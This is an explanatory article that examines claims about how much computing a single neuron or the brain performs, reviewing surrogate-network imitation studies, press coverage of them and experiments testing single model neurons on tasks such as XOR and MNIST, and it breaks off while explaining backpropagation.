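# Claims about the computing power of neurons and brains as grounds for AI design

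## The claims, and the terms needed to judge them

A neuron is a nerve cell, and the human brain contains about 86 billion of them. Scientists have compared neurons to the parts of a computer since the 1940s. Engineers used a simplified idea of the neuron to build artificial neural networks, the technique behind today's AI systems, and some neuroscientists now use those networks to measure what a living neuron can do. The public hears these comparisons as claims about how much computing a neuron or a brain performs, often with advice about AI.

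Several such statements appeared in 2026. Scientific American's *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells’ computing power*, an article on recordings from the neurons of live mice, quotes Antonio Fernandez-Ruiz, a neuroscientist at Cornell University who was not involved in the work. He suggested that perhaps the best analogy is that "a neuron itself is already a neural network". Steigman (2026), in a press release about research at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, described the computational capabilities of one human neuron as comparable to those of a deep neural network. Xinhua's *Chinese team reveals how brain neurons support flexible decision-making* (2026) contains the claim that "a single neuron is itself a microcomputer". Both the press release and the Xinhua article end by suggesting that AI engineers could learn from neurons.

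### Four kinds of claim

Statements of this sort compare the neuron, or the brain, with quite different things.

Steigman claims that **a neuron equals a deep neural network**, which consists of many simple artificial units arranged in layers, each layer passing its results to the next. The claim expresses the neuron's size as a number of layers or units in an AI system.

**A neuron equals a supercomputer.** Sometimes this claim appears only in a headline. The headline of Antena 3's *Descoperirea care ar putea rescrie manualele de neurologie*, a Romanian report, says that a single neuron works like a supercomputer, but the text calls it a "microcomputer". The report cites SciTechDaily, whose *A Single Human Neuron Is Far More Powerful Than Scientists Thought* covered the Hebrew University work and compared the neuron only with a deep network. Other versions of the claim rest on a count of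 operations. In Digital Podcast's *Dr. Stuart Hameroff On Quantum Consciousness and Moving Singularity Goal Posts*, Hameroff, who has spent twenty years studying microtubules, the protein tubes inside cells, says each neuron performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second (a one followed by 15 zeros).

**Synapses or brains store vast amounts of information.** Synapses are the junctions between neurons. In the Salk Institute's *Memory Capacity of the Brain is 10 Times More Than Previously Thought* (2016), Salk neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski estimated the brain's memory capacity to be "at least a petabyte" (10¹⁵ bytes) and compared that with the World Wide Web.

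**A brain runs at some number of operations a second.** According to NIST's *Brain-Inspired Computing Can Help Us Create Faster, More Energy-Efficient Devices*, a post on the US standards institute's blog, the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁸ mathematical operations a second on 20 watts. Live Science's *Intel unveils largest-ever AI 'neuromorphic computer' that mimics the human brain* reported that a team in Australia, which planned a brain-imitating computer named DeepSouth, equated the brain's rate with 228 trillion "synaptic operations" a second. NIST's figure is more than 4,000 times as large, but neither is necessarily wrong, because a synaptic operation is not the same as a mathematical operation.

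### Neurons and artificial units

A typical neuron has a cell body, branches called dendrites that receive signals from other cells, and a long fibre called an axon that carries the neuron's own signal away. The tips of the axon connect to other cells, mostly on their dendrites, at junctions called synapses, where a very thin gap separates the two cells.

A neuron maintains a voltage across its membrane. When that voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open and produce a spike, a brief jump in voltage that travels down the axon. At a synapse, the spike can release chemicals that cross the gap and push the receiving cell's voltage up or down. Neuroscientists often summarise the expected size of that push in a single number, the synaptic weight. The weight changes with past activity in the two cells, as Carlsmith (2020) explains in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to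 Match the Human Brain?*, a survey of estimates for the funder Open Philanthropy. Most accounts of learning and memory start from such changes.

The simplest model of the whole cell is the point neuron. It treats the neuron as one unit that sums its weighted inputs and applies one output rule, so it makes no difference where on the dendritic tree an input arrives. Xinhua notes that most studies long used some version of this model. The model loses little if dendrites only conduct signals to the cell body. But if two active synapses side by side on one branch have more effect than the same two on separate branches, the branch transforms its inputs before they reach the cell body, and one weighted sum no longer describes the cell. UT Southwestern's *Dendrites may be key to learning and memory, study suggests* (2026), the press release behind the Scientific American article, refers to this possibility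 when it calls dendrites "minicomputers".

Artificial networks took over the point neuron in an even barer form. A single artificial unit computes

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b), or for short y = f(Σ wᵢxᵢ + b).

The x's are the input numbers, each w is the weight on one input, b is a constant called the bias, f is a fixed output rule and y is the output number. The formula descends from a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. They treated the neuron as a logic device that either turns on or doesn't, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) recounts. The formula can reproduce their idea with two inputs that are each 0 or 1. Suppose both weights are 1, b is −2, and f gives 1 when the sum is zero or more and 0 otherwise. The unit then turns on only when both inputs are on, which is the logical operation AND. If b is −1 instead, the unit turns on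 when at least one input is on, which is OR.

Units in current networks mostly output graded numbers instead of 0 or 1. A common choice of f returns zero for a negative sum and otherwise returns the sum unchanged. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, which training adjusts, and a unit with n inputs has n + 1 of them. People compare a parameter with the strength of a synapse, but the comparison is loose, partly because the basic formula doesn't include time. The formula takes all the inputs at once, whereas a living neuron receives spikes spread over milliseconds and may respond differently if their order changes.

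### Bits and FLOP/s

A bit is a choice between two values, 0 or 1, and eight bits make a byte. A system's storage capacity is how many bits it could store, and its information rate is how many bits pass through it per second. We could know that a brain has a petabyte of storage capacity without knowing how much of it the brain uses or how fast information enters or leaves.

Processing is usually measured in floating point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these per second. An artificial unit with n inputs needs n multiplications and n additions each time it runs, so it uses about two FLOP per weight, plus whatever f takes. Carlsmith gave about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, and about 4 × 10¹⁷ for Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost around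 $1 billion. Hameroff's neuron would match ten V100s if one of his operations were worth one FLOP.

A blogger who covered the 2009 Singularity Summit for The New Atlantis called attempts to count the brain's operations ridiculous, because neither a brain nor even a computer has a fundamental unit of operation. One machine may need thousands of steps for what another does in one. Computers can still be measured by agreeing on a standard operation and counting how many of those each performs. But converting a count of switching proteins into FLOP/s requires an argument for how many floating-point operations each switch represents. Some authors also confuse the units. Tuszynski (2006) arrived at "one gigabyte of processing power per neuron", but a gigabyte is a unit of storage and cannot measure processing.

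### Three meanings of "equivalent"

When someone calls a neuron equivalent to a network, or a brain to so many FLOP/s, the word can have any of three meanings.

A neuron's computing power can mean the amount of computation needed to simulate the cell's physics. Neuroscientists do this with compartmental models, which divide a neuron into many small electrical segments and solve equations for each one at each time step. The amount of computation depends on how fine the segments are and how much chemistry the modeller includes.

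A neuron's computing power can mean how much computation it takes to reproduce the cell's outgoing spikes from its incoming ones, regardless of what happens inside the cell. Steigman uses "equivalent" in this sense, since the Hebrew University group rated a neuron by how hard it was for an artificial network to learn to imitate it.

It can also mean the computation needed to do the same useful job by any method, even if nothing inside the computer resembles a brain. Carlsmith asks how much that is for the whole brain. His examples include writing code that solves a described software problem within an hour, and reviewing a scientific paper within a week as well as an average reviewer would.

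A pocket calculator shows how much the three measures can differ. The figures here are invented but plausible for a cheap model. Suppose someone types 37 + 45 =, which takes six key presses, and the chip works for a total of a hundredth of a second. The chip has 5,000 transistors, the tiny switches that make up digital circuits.

- *Simulating the transistors.* A program follows every transistor in steps of a ten-millionth of a second and spends 10 FLOP on each transistor at each step. A hundredth of a second contains 100,000 steps, so the sum costs 5 billion FLOP.
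- *Copying the responses.* An engineer who cannot open the case records which keys lead to which displays and trains a network on the records. If the network has 100,000 parameters and spends two FLOP on each of them per key press, six presses cost 1.2 million FLOP.
- *Adding the two numbers.* This costs one FLOP.

Each of the three figures could be given as the amount of computing the calculator does, yet the highest is five billion times the lowest. The 1.2 million figure is the hardest to interpret because it depends on the imitator as much as on the calculator. A programmer who knew the rules for rounding, overflow and a second press of the equals key could write a copy that needs perhaps a few hundred operations. So a large imitating network may mean that the device is complicated, or that the engineer has not found a compact description of it.

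Everybody knows what useful job a calculator does, but we rarely know this about neurons. Carlsmith points out that, outside the systems closest to the senses and muscles, neuroscientists do not know what high-level task most circuits of neurons perform, which makes it very hard to say which model of a circuit is adequate. The first two amounts of computation are easier to estimate, and readers then mistake those estimates for estimates of the third.

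A reader commenting on the NIST post asked what "equivalent" meant and how anyone had measured it. Advait Madhavan, who wrote the post, pointed to an Oxford report on brain emulation that lists researchers' estimates. He gave their range as 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ and described the calculations as back of the envelope. The post had used the top of that thousandfold range. Madhavan also made a distinction similar to the one between simulating the brain's physics and performing its tasks. He said biologists hope to explain behaviour by emulating the brain, while computer scientists think a computer can do anything the brain does.

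### What people conclude about AI

People use these estimates to support conclusions about how to design AI, how much hardware it needs, and what it can do. An estimate must meet different requirements to support each kind of conclusion.

The design argument holds that since neurons are complex, AI should have complex units too. *大脑如何“随机应变”？* (张, 2026), a China Youth Daily report, quotes Xu Ninglong, who led the research that Xinhua described. He said that today's large models treat the neuron as a single point, so each unit computes weakly. The models therefore depend on very large networks, which he called highly inefficient. In Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?*, Idan Segev of the Hebrew University went further and called for replacing every simple unit in a deep network with a unit that is itself deep.

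A neuron being hard to imitate supports this conclusion only if its complexity helps with the tasks people want from AI, and helps more than using the same amount of computation for additional simple units. A successful imitation is some evidence against the conclusion, because it shows that simple units can already do what the complex one does. The complex unit would then need to do it with fewer resources or learn it from less data to have an advantage. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told the same magazine that he considered any computational advantage an open question.

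Arguments about the hardware AI needs require an estimate, in FLOP/s, of the computing needed to do the brain's useful work. *Consciousness Connects Our Brains to the Fundamental Level of the Universe*, on the site Writings by Ray Kurzweil, gives the brain 10¹⁸ operations a second by counting synaptic events and 10²⁷ by counting microtubule events. Hameroff presents his microtubule count as a reason to move the "goal posts" for the Singularity, the predicted moment when machines overtake people. Meeting the second figure would take a computer a billion times as fast as meeting the first. But both figures count events inside the brain, and neither is an estimate of the least computing that would do the brain's work.

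Carlsmith writes that his methods can offer evidence that a certain amount of computing power is enough, given the right software, but do not directly show the minimum needed. A machine would also need enough memory and fast enough access to it. Running a system takes much less computation than training it. He cites an image-recognition network that used about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture and about 10¹⁹ FLOP in training.

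The last conclusion is that AI cannot do, or will not soon do, what people can. A columnist in ITPro's *The human brain is far more complex than AI researchers imagine* argues against the idea that artificial general intelligence is close, citing the imitation of a single neuron and an estimate of the brain's information capacity. In a 2010 New Scientist article quoted in Mind Matters' *Even the axons in our nerve cells are “smart PCs”* (2019), Brian J. Ford wrote that the brain might be a trillion times more capable than people imagine and that "artificial intelligence" is therefore a misnomer.

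A limit on AI is the hardest conclusion to support with an estimate of a neuron's computing power. Even a perfect estimate would describe only one way of doing a job, the one that evolved. Deriving a limit from it also requires showing that no system built from simpler parts can do the same job with feasible resources, and a single system that does so would refute the argument.

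## Measuring a neuron by the network needed to imitate it

The claim that a neuron equals a deep neural network goes back to an experiment at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, trained artificial networks, called surrogate networks, to imitate a neuron and looked for the smallest one that did it well. They proposed that network's size as an index of the neuron's computational power. The journal *Neuron* published the work in 2021, and the study behind Steigman's 2026 press release uses a modified form of the method.

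### The imitation experiment

The neuron was a computer simulation of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large cell in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. The simulation was a compartmental model of a rat cell that Segev and other researchers had built in 2011. Each piece of dendrite in the model contains 12 kinds of ion channels, the pores that let current through the membrane.

The group put two synapses on every segment of the dendritic tree, an excitatory one that makes the cell more likely to fire and an inhibitory one that makes it less likely. They sent random spikes into these synapses in six-second runs, varying the spike rate over time so that the input had both quiet and busy periods. The simulation recorded the voltage at the cell body and whether the cell fired in each millisecond. The group then trained surrogate networks of different shapes and sizes to predict both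 from the same input spikes, and compared their predictions on runs not used in training.

The network imitates a simulated neuron rather than a living one, so even a perfect match would reproduce any errors in the simulation.

The group scored the predicted spikes by the area under the curve, or AUC. For every millisecond, the network gives a number for how likely a spike is. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen millisecond in which the simulated cell fired got a higher number than a randomly chosen one in which it did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

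A surrogate with an AUC of 0.99 can still raise many false alarms, because a neuron is silent in almost every millisecond. In one of the group's tests, the target fired 2.1 times a second and the surrogate reached an AUC of 0.997. The group set the surrogate's threshold to allow false alarms in 0.2% of the silent milliseconds, which is about two a second, nearly as many as the real spikes. These false alarms include spikes predicted a millisecond early or late.

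The target in that test was an integrate-and-fire neuron, which is a point neuron whose behavior depends on time. The effect of each input fades within tens of milliseconds, and the voltage resets after every spike. A network with a single hidden unit between the inputs and the output was enough to imitate it. After training, the network's weights shrank exponentially for older inputs, matching the way inputs fade in the neuron.

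The full pyramidal cell was much harder to imitate. The group first tried networks in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, but none fitted well at any width or depth they tried. They succeeded with a temporal convolutional network, which slides a set of filters along the recent history of the inputs. Each layer combines the results of the layer below over a short stretch of time. With seven layers of 128 filters, or channels, the network reached an AUC of 0.991 and accounted for 94.6% of the variance in the voltage at the cell body. This is the "deep network" of the headlines. Hebrew University's press release *Neurons are Smarter than we Thought*, issued for the 2021 paper, gives the depth as five to seven layers.

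Beniaguev and colleagues then looked for the part of the cell that made it so hard to imitate. They suspected the NMDA receptor, a synaptic channel that passes more current when the voltage around it is already high, so that active synapses close together amplify one another. They removed the NMDA currents from the simulation, leaving only excitatory synapses whose channels do not depend on voltage. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units then imitated the simplified cell as well (AUC 0.991) as the seven-layer network had imitated the full cell. The simplified cell still had its branches and other channels, and a single unit could not imitate it, but removing one type of receptor had eliminated the need for most of the layers.

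A small network can imitate the effect of NMDA receptors when they act on a small scale. The group took a model of a mouse cell, activated nine excitatory synapses with NMDA receptors on one branch, and trained a network to predict the voltage at the cell body. One layer of four hidden units was enough. One of the four learned to respond when inputs arrived in order from the tip of the branch towards the cell body, a preference that other researchers had found in this kind of dendrite. The trained network predicted the peak voltage for different orders of activation with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.86 for the formula those researchers had proposed.

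The surrogate of the full cell also ran several orders of magnitude faster than the compartmental model. As with the pocket calculator, imitating the cell's responses therefore takes far less computation than simulating its physics.

Beniaguev and colleagues describe their measure as an upper bound on the complexity of the neuron's behaviour. They write that a much smaller network might also imitate the neuron, and that their training might have failed to find it. They had searched only two families of network and thought it likely that a wider search would find more compact ones. To help with that search, they released their simulated inputs and outputs.

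They also pointed out that a neuron learns differently from an ordinary deep network. Training can change the weights in every layer of an artificial network. In the scheme they propose for the cortex, learning changes only the input weights, which stand for the synapses. The hidden layers describe how the cell's branches and membrane respond, and their weights stay fixed. So a neuron that takes seven layers to imitate cannot learn everything that a seven-layer network can. The neuron also has fewer adjustable parameters than the network that imitates it, unless parts of the cell other than the synapses change a great deal with experience, which neuroscientists still debate.

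### Smaller networks for the same cell

Other researchers could use the released data, known as NeuronIO, to test the upper bound. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) trained other surrogates on the data to find how small each could be while still reaching an AUC of 0.991. The convolutional network had needed about 10 million parameters. An LSTM, a standard recurrent network that carries a memory from one time step to the next, needed 266,000. The new Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron needed 53,000, and a variant called Branch-ELM needed about 8,000.

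In the ELM neuron, each input spike leaves a trace that fades. At every step a small network with one hidden layer takes all the traces, together with the current contents of memory, and works out an update. The memory is a short list of numbers, and each changes by a rule of this form (leaving out a scaling constant):

new value = k × old value + (1 − k) × update.

The constant k sets how slowly the number fades. Spieler and colleagues found a timescale of 25 milliseconds most useful, which makes k about 0.96 with steps of one millisecond. After 25 steps with no updates, about 37% of the old value is left. The output, a prediction of whether the cell fires, is a weighted sum of the memory.

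Branch-ELM also uses the fact that neighbouring inputs in the data usually sit next to each other on the same dendrite. It sums these inputs in groups, as if each group were a branch, before passing the sums to the hidden layer. The fit got worse when Spieler and colleagues ignored the real arrangement of the inputs, so part of the reduction in model size comes from what the designers knew about dendrites.

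At two FLOP per weight and 1,000 predictions a second, a network needs about 2,000 FLOP/s for each parameter. This estimate leaves out small operations, such as fading the traces, and assumes that the convolutional network stores its intermediate results instead of recomputing them each millisecond. For comparison, the last row of the table gives the FLOP/s for one ordinary artificial unit with the same 1,278 inputs as the simulated cell.

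| Network | Parameters | Cost in FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network, seven layers | about 10,000,000 | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| LSTM | 266,000 | 5 × 10⁸ |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 | 1 × 10⁸ |
| Branch-ELM neuron | about 8,100 | 2 × 10⁷ |
| One artificial unit (does not fit the cell) | 1,279 | 3 × 10⁶ |

The first four rows cover the same cell at the same standard of accuracy, but the computation required falls by a factor of more than a thousand. In theory, a V100 graphics chip with 10¹⁴ FLOP/s could run about 5,000 of the convolutional surrogates in real time, or about 5 million Branch-ELM neurons. Any whole-brain estimate that multiplies the computation for one neuron by the number of neurons varies by the same factor, depending on which network is used.

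This result makes it hard to maintain that one neuron equals a deep network. The neuron was the same in 2020 and 2023, but the network used to imitate it was different. The convolutional network was large at least partly because it has no memory, so for every prediction it has to reconstruct the cell's state from a long window of past inputs. A recurrent network keeps that state and updates it, much as a real cell keeps a voltage.

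A recurrent network is deep in time if each time step counts as a layer. Over 100 milliseconds, the ELM neuron applies its hidden layer 100 times in a row, so one could draw it as a network with 100 layers. But an integrate-and-fire neuron also updates its state at every step, so it would be deep in this sense too. If the original claim relied on this kind of depth, we could no longer learn anything about dendrites from it.

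The claim that neurons are complex still partly holds. Spieler and colleagues found that an accurate ELM neuron needs between 10 and 20 memory values, many more than conventional simplified models of neurons have, and that the fit becomes much worse without the hidden layer. Branch-ELM has about six times as many parameters as a single artificial unit with the same inputs, but far fewer than ten million. Its parameter count may fall further, since one version with 5,329 parameters still passed the threshold. All of these numbers are upper bounds, and none of the experiments shows the minimum.

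The required network size also depends on choices made before training. One is what counts as a good enough fit, as Spieler and colleagues note. Another is the number of inputs. The simulated cell has 1,278, while Beniaguev and colleagues write that real cells receive thousands, and a surrogate with more inputs needs more weights. Nobody has measured how large a network is needed to imitate a pyramidal cell working normally in an animal.

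### Human cells and rat cells

The same group's 2026 study gives every neuron the same surrogate network and measures how badly that network imitates it, so the method doesn't depend on finding the smallest network. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) published the study in July as *Dendritic morphology and synaptic nonlinearities enhance functional complexity in human cortical neurons*. Its preprint, *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex* by Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, describes the method. The team also posted its trained networks and the published paper's scores on Hugging Face as *FCI neuron TCNs*.

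The team built compartmental models from the shapes of 24 real pyramidal cells, 12 human and 12 rat, with three from each of layers 2/3, 4, 5 and 6 of the cortex. As before, they drove each model with random spikes, in 12,000 runs of ten seconds. They adjusted the input so that every model fired about once a second, because a difference in firing rate could otherwise distort the comparison. Then they trained a temporal convolutional network with three layers of 128 channels on each cell and turned its AUC into a Functional Complexity Index:

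FCI = ½ × log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)).

An AUC of 0.999 gives an index of 0, and an AUC of 0.9 gives 1. The worse the prediction, the higher the index.

The human cells averaged 0.3803 and the rat cells 0.2244. The lowest published human score, 0.3146, is above the highest rat score, 0.2510. The most complex human cells came from layer 2/3, which is thicker in people relative to the other layers, and the most complex rat cells from layer 5.

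Converted back to AUCs, these averages are about 0.994 for the human cells and 0.997 for the rat cells. This means the network ranked a silent millisecond above one with a spike in roughly six out of 1,000 such pairs for a typical human cell, and three out of 1,000 for a typical rat cell. With three layers, the AUC was above 0.992 for all 12 human cells. In 2020, a seven-layer network with an AUC of 0.991 counted as a good fit for a rat cell, so by that standard three layers would have been enough for every human cell in the study. The comparison is rough because the newer neuron models leave out all voltage-dependent channels in the dendrites except the NMDA receptors. Aizenbud and colleagues explain that models with more active dendrites, checked against experiments, are still rare.

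The team traced the difference between the species to the cells' shape and synapses. Of 58 measurements of shape, the total surface area of the dendrites predicted the index best, accounting for 74% of its variance. The number of branches between forks accounted for only 29%. When the team gave rat synapses to all 24 cells, the human cells still scored higher, but by less. Human synapses have stronger NMDA currents that also rise more steeply with voltage, and the index went up clearly only when a model had both properties. The team took these properties from earlier experiments, so this part of the result depends on the accuracy of those experiments. Aizenbud and colleagues cite one study with conflicting findings.

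A relative index avoids part of the objection to the absolute one. If a convolutional network is bad at imitating neurons, it is bad at imitating both rat and human cells, so the ranking could be right even though the size of the network means little. There is some evidence for this, since the ranking stayed almost the same when the team repeated the measurement on some of the cells with networks of two and seven layers. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a review of such models, compares one human cell with one rat cell and finds a worse fit for the human cell at every depth.

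But these networks are all convolutional. If human cells rely more on something that convolutional networks handle badly, the gap would appear at every depth and might shrink with a better imitator. Running Branch-ELM on the same 24 cells would be a good test of this. The index also conflates how complicated a cell's responses are with how hard they are to learn from a fixed amount of data. The models have a pair of synapses on every micrometre of dendrite, so a larger cell has more inputs and its network has more weights to get right. Chance also affects the scores. The team trained three networks on each cell, differing only in their random starting point, and published the best score. For one rat cell the three scores were 0.3148, 0.2697 and 0.2510, a range about two-fifths as large as the difference between the species.

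Dismissing the ranking on these grounds would be too harsh, because the averages are far enough apart that this much noise wouldn't change their order.

The ranking supports only the claim that, on average, these models of human cells are harder for this type of network to imitate than these models of rat cells.

The human cells may be harder to imitate without computing more, although Steigman's press release treats a neuron that is harder to imitate as more powerful. For example, a small network could do no better than guess at the output of a chip that produces pseudo-random spikes. The AUC would be 0.5 and the index 1.35, far above any neuron in the study, even though the chip would do no useful work.

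### From the paper to the headlines

The preprint compares people only with rats, and mentions non-human primates as a subject for future work. Steigman's release changed the rats to "other mammals". Xinhua's *Study finds individual human brain cells capable of complex computations* (2026) repeated the change, although it was otherwise restrained. Dolan (2026) also repeated it in *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*, but later gave the correct species and explained that the whole study rested on simulations. The change matters because the release presents the result as a clue to what makes the human brain unique, and a difference between people and rats could just as well be a difference between large and small mammals, or between primates and rodents.

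Press coverage also misreported the method. The study used the same three-layer network for every cell, but SciTechDaily reported that more capable cells required deeper and more elaborate networks, and Antena 3 reported that human neurons needed much more complex AI models. The error is partly understandable, because the preprint states that a neuron with a higher index typically requires a deeper network. Nautilus' *We May Owe Our Intelligence to Our Unique Neurons* compared the study to John Henry, the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill, but the neuron and the network never competed at a task. The network only had to copy the simulated neuron, which it did rather well.

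Rambler's *Расшифрована работа нейронов коры мозга*, a Russian report, stated that the index of the human neuron was on average 1.7 times that of the rat. The division is correct, but the ratio is meaningless because the index is a logarithm whose zero point is a convention. If the team had set the zero at an AUC of 0.9999 instead of 0.999, and still assigned an index of 1 to an AUC of 0.9, the same networks would have given averages of about 0.59 for the human neuron and 0.48 for the rat, a ratio of about 1.2.

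Most misleadingly, Steigman's release gives telling cats from dogs as an example of the computations a human neuron can perform. The preprint contains no test with images; the cells received random spikes. SciTechDaily wrote, with some caution, that such distinctions were possible in principle. NEWSru's *Возможно, интеллект человека зависит не от масштаба мозга*, a report in Russian from Israel, said that a single cell can distinguish visual images and that only a large artificial network can do the same. Hebrew University's 2021 release had already used a cat as an example, but more modestly. It quoted Segev's hope that AI built from neuron-like units might learn to recognise a cat from fewer examples, and his warning that the group still had to prove it.

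Some of the coverage was better than the release. *Human brain cells may be far more powerful computers than scientists thought*, in The Brighter Side of News, mentioned the rats, gave both averages, explained that the artificial network was fixed, and warned that one human neuron does not replace a network.

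## What tasks a single neuron can perform

The imitation experiments fed random spikes to simulated cells, so they could not show whether a neuron's complicated responses are useful. Other researchers have tested single neurons on tasks with right and wrong answers. Nearly all of these neurons are also simulated, and much of the work builds on a small logical task that a point neuron cannot do.

### Exclusive-or

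Exclusive-or (XOR) takes two inputs, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Two switches that control the same staircase light work like this, since flipping either one changes whether the light is on.

An artificial unit can compute AND and OR, but no choice of weights and bias makes it compute XOR. If f gives 1 for a sum of zero or more, the unit would have to meet four conditions:

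- neither input on, answer 0: b < 0
- only the first on, answer 1: w₁ + b ≥ 0
- only the second on, answer 1: w₂ + b ≥ 0
- both on, answer 0: w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ −b. Since b is negative, −b is positive, and the last condition fails. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made XOR their main example of this limit in 1969, as cybertronai recounts in online notes on neural networks.

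A cell with two branches can compute XOR, firing when exactly one of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, is 1 and the other is 0. Branch A could pass on x₁ − x₂ and branch B x₂ − x₁, with each passing on zero when its result is negative. The cell body adds the two and fires if the sum is at least 0.5.

| x₁ | x₂ | Branch A | Branch B | Sum | Fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
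| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

If the branches also passed on negative numbers, their outputs would always cancel and the cell would never fire. The branches help only because they are nonlinear, meaning their output is not a plain weighted sum of their inputs.

This design needs each input cell to excite one branch and inhibit the other. Cortical cells normally either excite all their targets or inhibit all of them. Lauditi, Malatesta and colleagues follow this constraint in *Impact of dendritic non-linearities on the computational capabilities of neurons* (2024). If all the synapses are excitatory and each branch responds more as its input increases, the cell cannot compute XOR with any number of branches, because an extra input can never switch it off.

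Such branches are better suited to another task, in which a cell with four inputs must fire when 1 and 2 are active together or when 3 and 4 are, but not for the mixed pairs 1 and 3 or 2 and 4. A point neuron can't do this either, because firing for both wanted pairs requires the four weights to add up to at least twice the threshold, while staying silent for both mixed pairs requires the same four weights to add up to less than that. A cell with inputs 1 and 2 on one branch and 3 and 4 on another can do it without inhibition if each branch responds only when both its inputs are active. NMDA receptors can make branches behave roughly like this.

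Even passive dendrites are enough for some tasks of this kind. In a passive dendrite, a second synapse close to an active one adds less than the first did, so the branch saturates. A cell with saturating branches can respond when inputs 1 and 3 are active on separate branches, but not when inputs 1 and 2 are active on the same branch. In *Passive Dendrites Enable Single Neurons to Compute Linearly Non-separable Functions*, Cazé, Humphries and Gutkin (2013) listed the logical functions that simple model cells can compute. They found that cells whose dendrites only saturate can compute some functions that no point neuron can.

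Some human dendrites seem able to compute XOR. Gidon and colleagues reported in 2020 that dendrites of human layer 2/3 cortical cells produce unusual calcium spikes. Either of two input pathways triggers a spike, but both together do not, according to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*. More input can therefore stop the dendrite from spiking, even when all the synapses are excitatory. *An AI methodology to reduce training intensity, error rates, and size* describes the two-pathway demonstration as coming from a compartmental model that reproduced these spikes.

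The dendrite behaved like XOR, but the cell body behaved like OR, so the XOR result never reached the axon, which carries the only signal that most other cells receive. However, Quanta Magazine's *Hidden Computational Power Found in the Arms of Neurons* presented the XOR finding as the latest in a long line of evidence that single neurons do more than anyone once imagined.

### The neuron as a small network

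In 2003 Poirazi, Brannon and Mel extended the idea of separate branches to a whole pyramidal cell. They modelled it as a two-layer network in which each branch is a unit with an S-shaped output rule and the cell body adds up the branches' outputs. They used this network to predict the firing rates of a detailed simulation. Beniaguev and colleagues later used seven layers, but their network had to predict the timing of every spike to the millisecond, not just firing rates.

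Lauditi and colleagues calculated how much a second layer adds to what a cell can learn. The cell must learn a randomly assigned yes or no answer for each of many random input patterns, and its capacity is the largest number of patterns it can learn without error. A point neuron with excitatory weights can learn one pattern per synapse if half the inputs are active in each pattern and half the answers are yes. Realistic branches, whose output rises gently, then steeply, and then levels off, increase this capacity.

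The increase in capacity depends strongly on a threshold in the dendrites. When that threshold is close to zero, the inputs stay in the range where the branches respond linearly, and the cell can learn no more than a point neuron. A neuron with nonlinear branches may therefore gain no capacity from them under its normal working conditions. The calculated capacities are also probably upper bounds, because the method uses an approximation.

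*Can Single Neurons Solve MNIST?* (Jones and Kording, 2020) tests a model neuron on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images, instead of random patterns. The neuron is a tree in which every fork combines two inputs and applies a nonlinear function, so the tree reduces 1,024 pixels at the tips to one output at the cell body. The paper also tests neurons with up to 32 copies of the tree, each receiving the whole image, to represent an axon that makes several synapses on the same neuron.

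Because a neuron either fires or doesn't, Jones and Kording had the model distinguish two kinds of picture at a time rather than sort all ten digits. They chose the pair that was hardest to separate with a linear classifier, their stand-in for a point neuron. They also trained ordinary networks with almost the same number of parameters as the trees. The network matched to a single tree has only three units, two hidden and one output, because each hidden unit connects to every pixel. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with 50% for guessing.

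| Pictures | Linear classifier | One tree | Three ordinary units | 32 trees | 65 ordinary units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 3 and 5 (MNIST) | 87.5 | 92.2 | 95.5 | 96.4 | 97.0 |
| Handwritten letters (EMNIST) | 58.2 | 85.2 | 97.8 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| Cats and dogs (CIFAR-10) | 52.5 | 56.1 | 55.9 | 57.8 | 56.5 |

The tree beat the linear classifier on six of the seven collections they tested, including these three. That classifier is only one way of fitting a weighted sum, and a better fit might have narrowed the gap. The comparison with ordinary units matters more for AI design. On the digits and letters, three ordinary units did better than a dendritic tree with the same number of parameters. With 32 copies, the tree nearly matched them on the digits and matched them on the letters. But Jones and Kording cite a figure of about four synapses from one axon onto the same neuron, an eighth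 of that number.

The tree scored 56% to 58% at telling cats from dogs, the example in Steigman's press release. Ordinary networks of the same size did no better, so the result isn't evidence of a weakness specific to dendrites.

### Training a detailed neuron

The Hebrew University group has since trained a much more realistic cell, a detailed model of a rat layer 5 pyramidal cell. In *What can a neuron compute*, a preprint from June 2026, Aizenbud, Beniaguev and colleagues looked for synapses that would make the model perform a chosen task. They call their method TwinProp because it applies backpropagation to a "digital twin" of the cell.

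Backpropagation is the standard method for training artificial networks. A program runs the network on an example, measures the error in the answer, and works backwards through the layers to find how a small change in each weight would affect that error. It then changes every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this for many examples.

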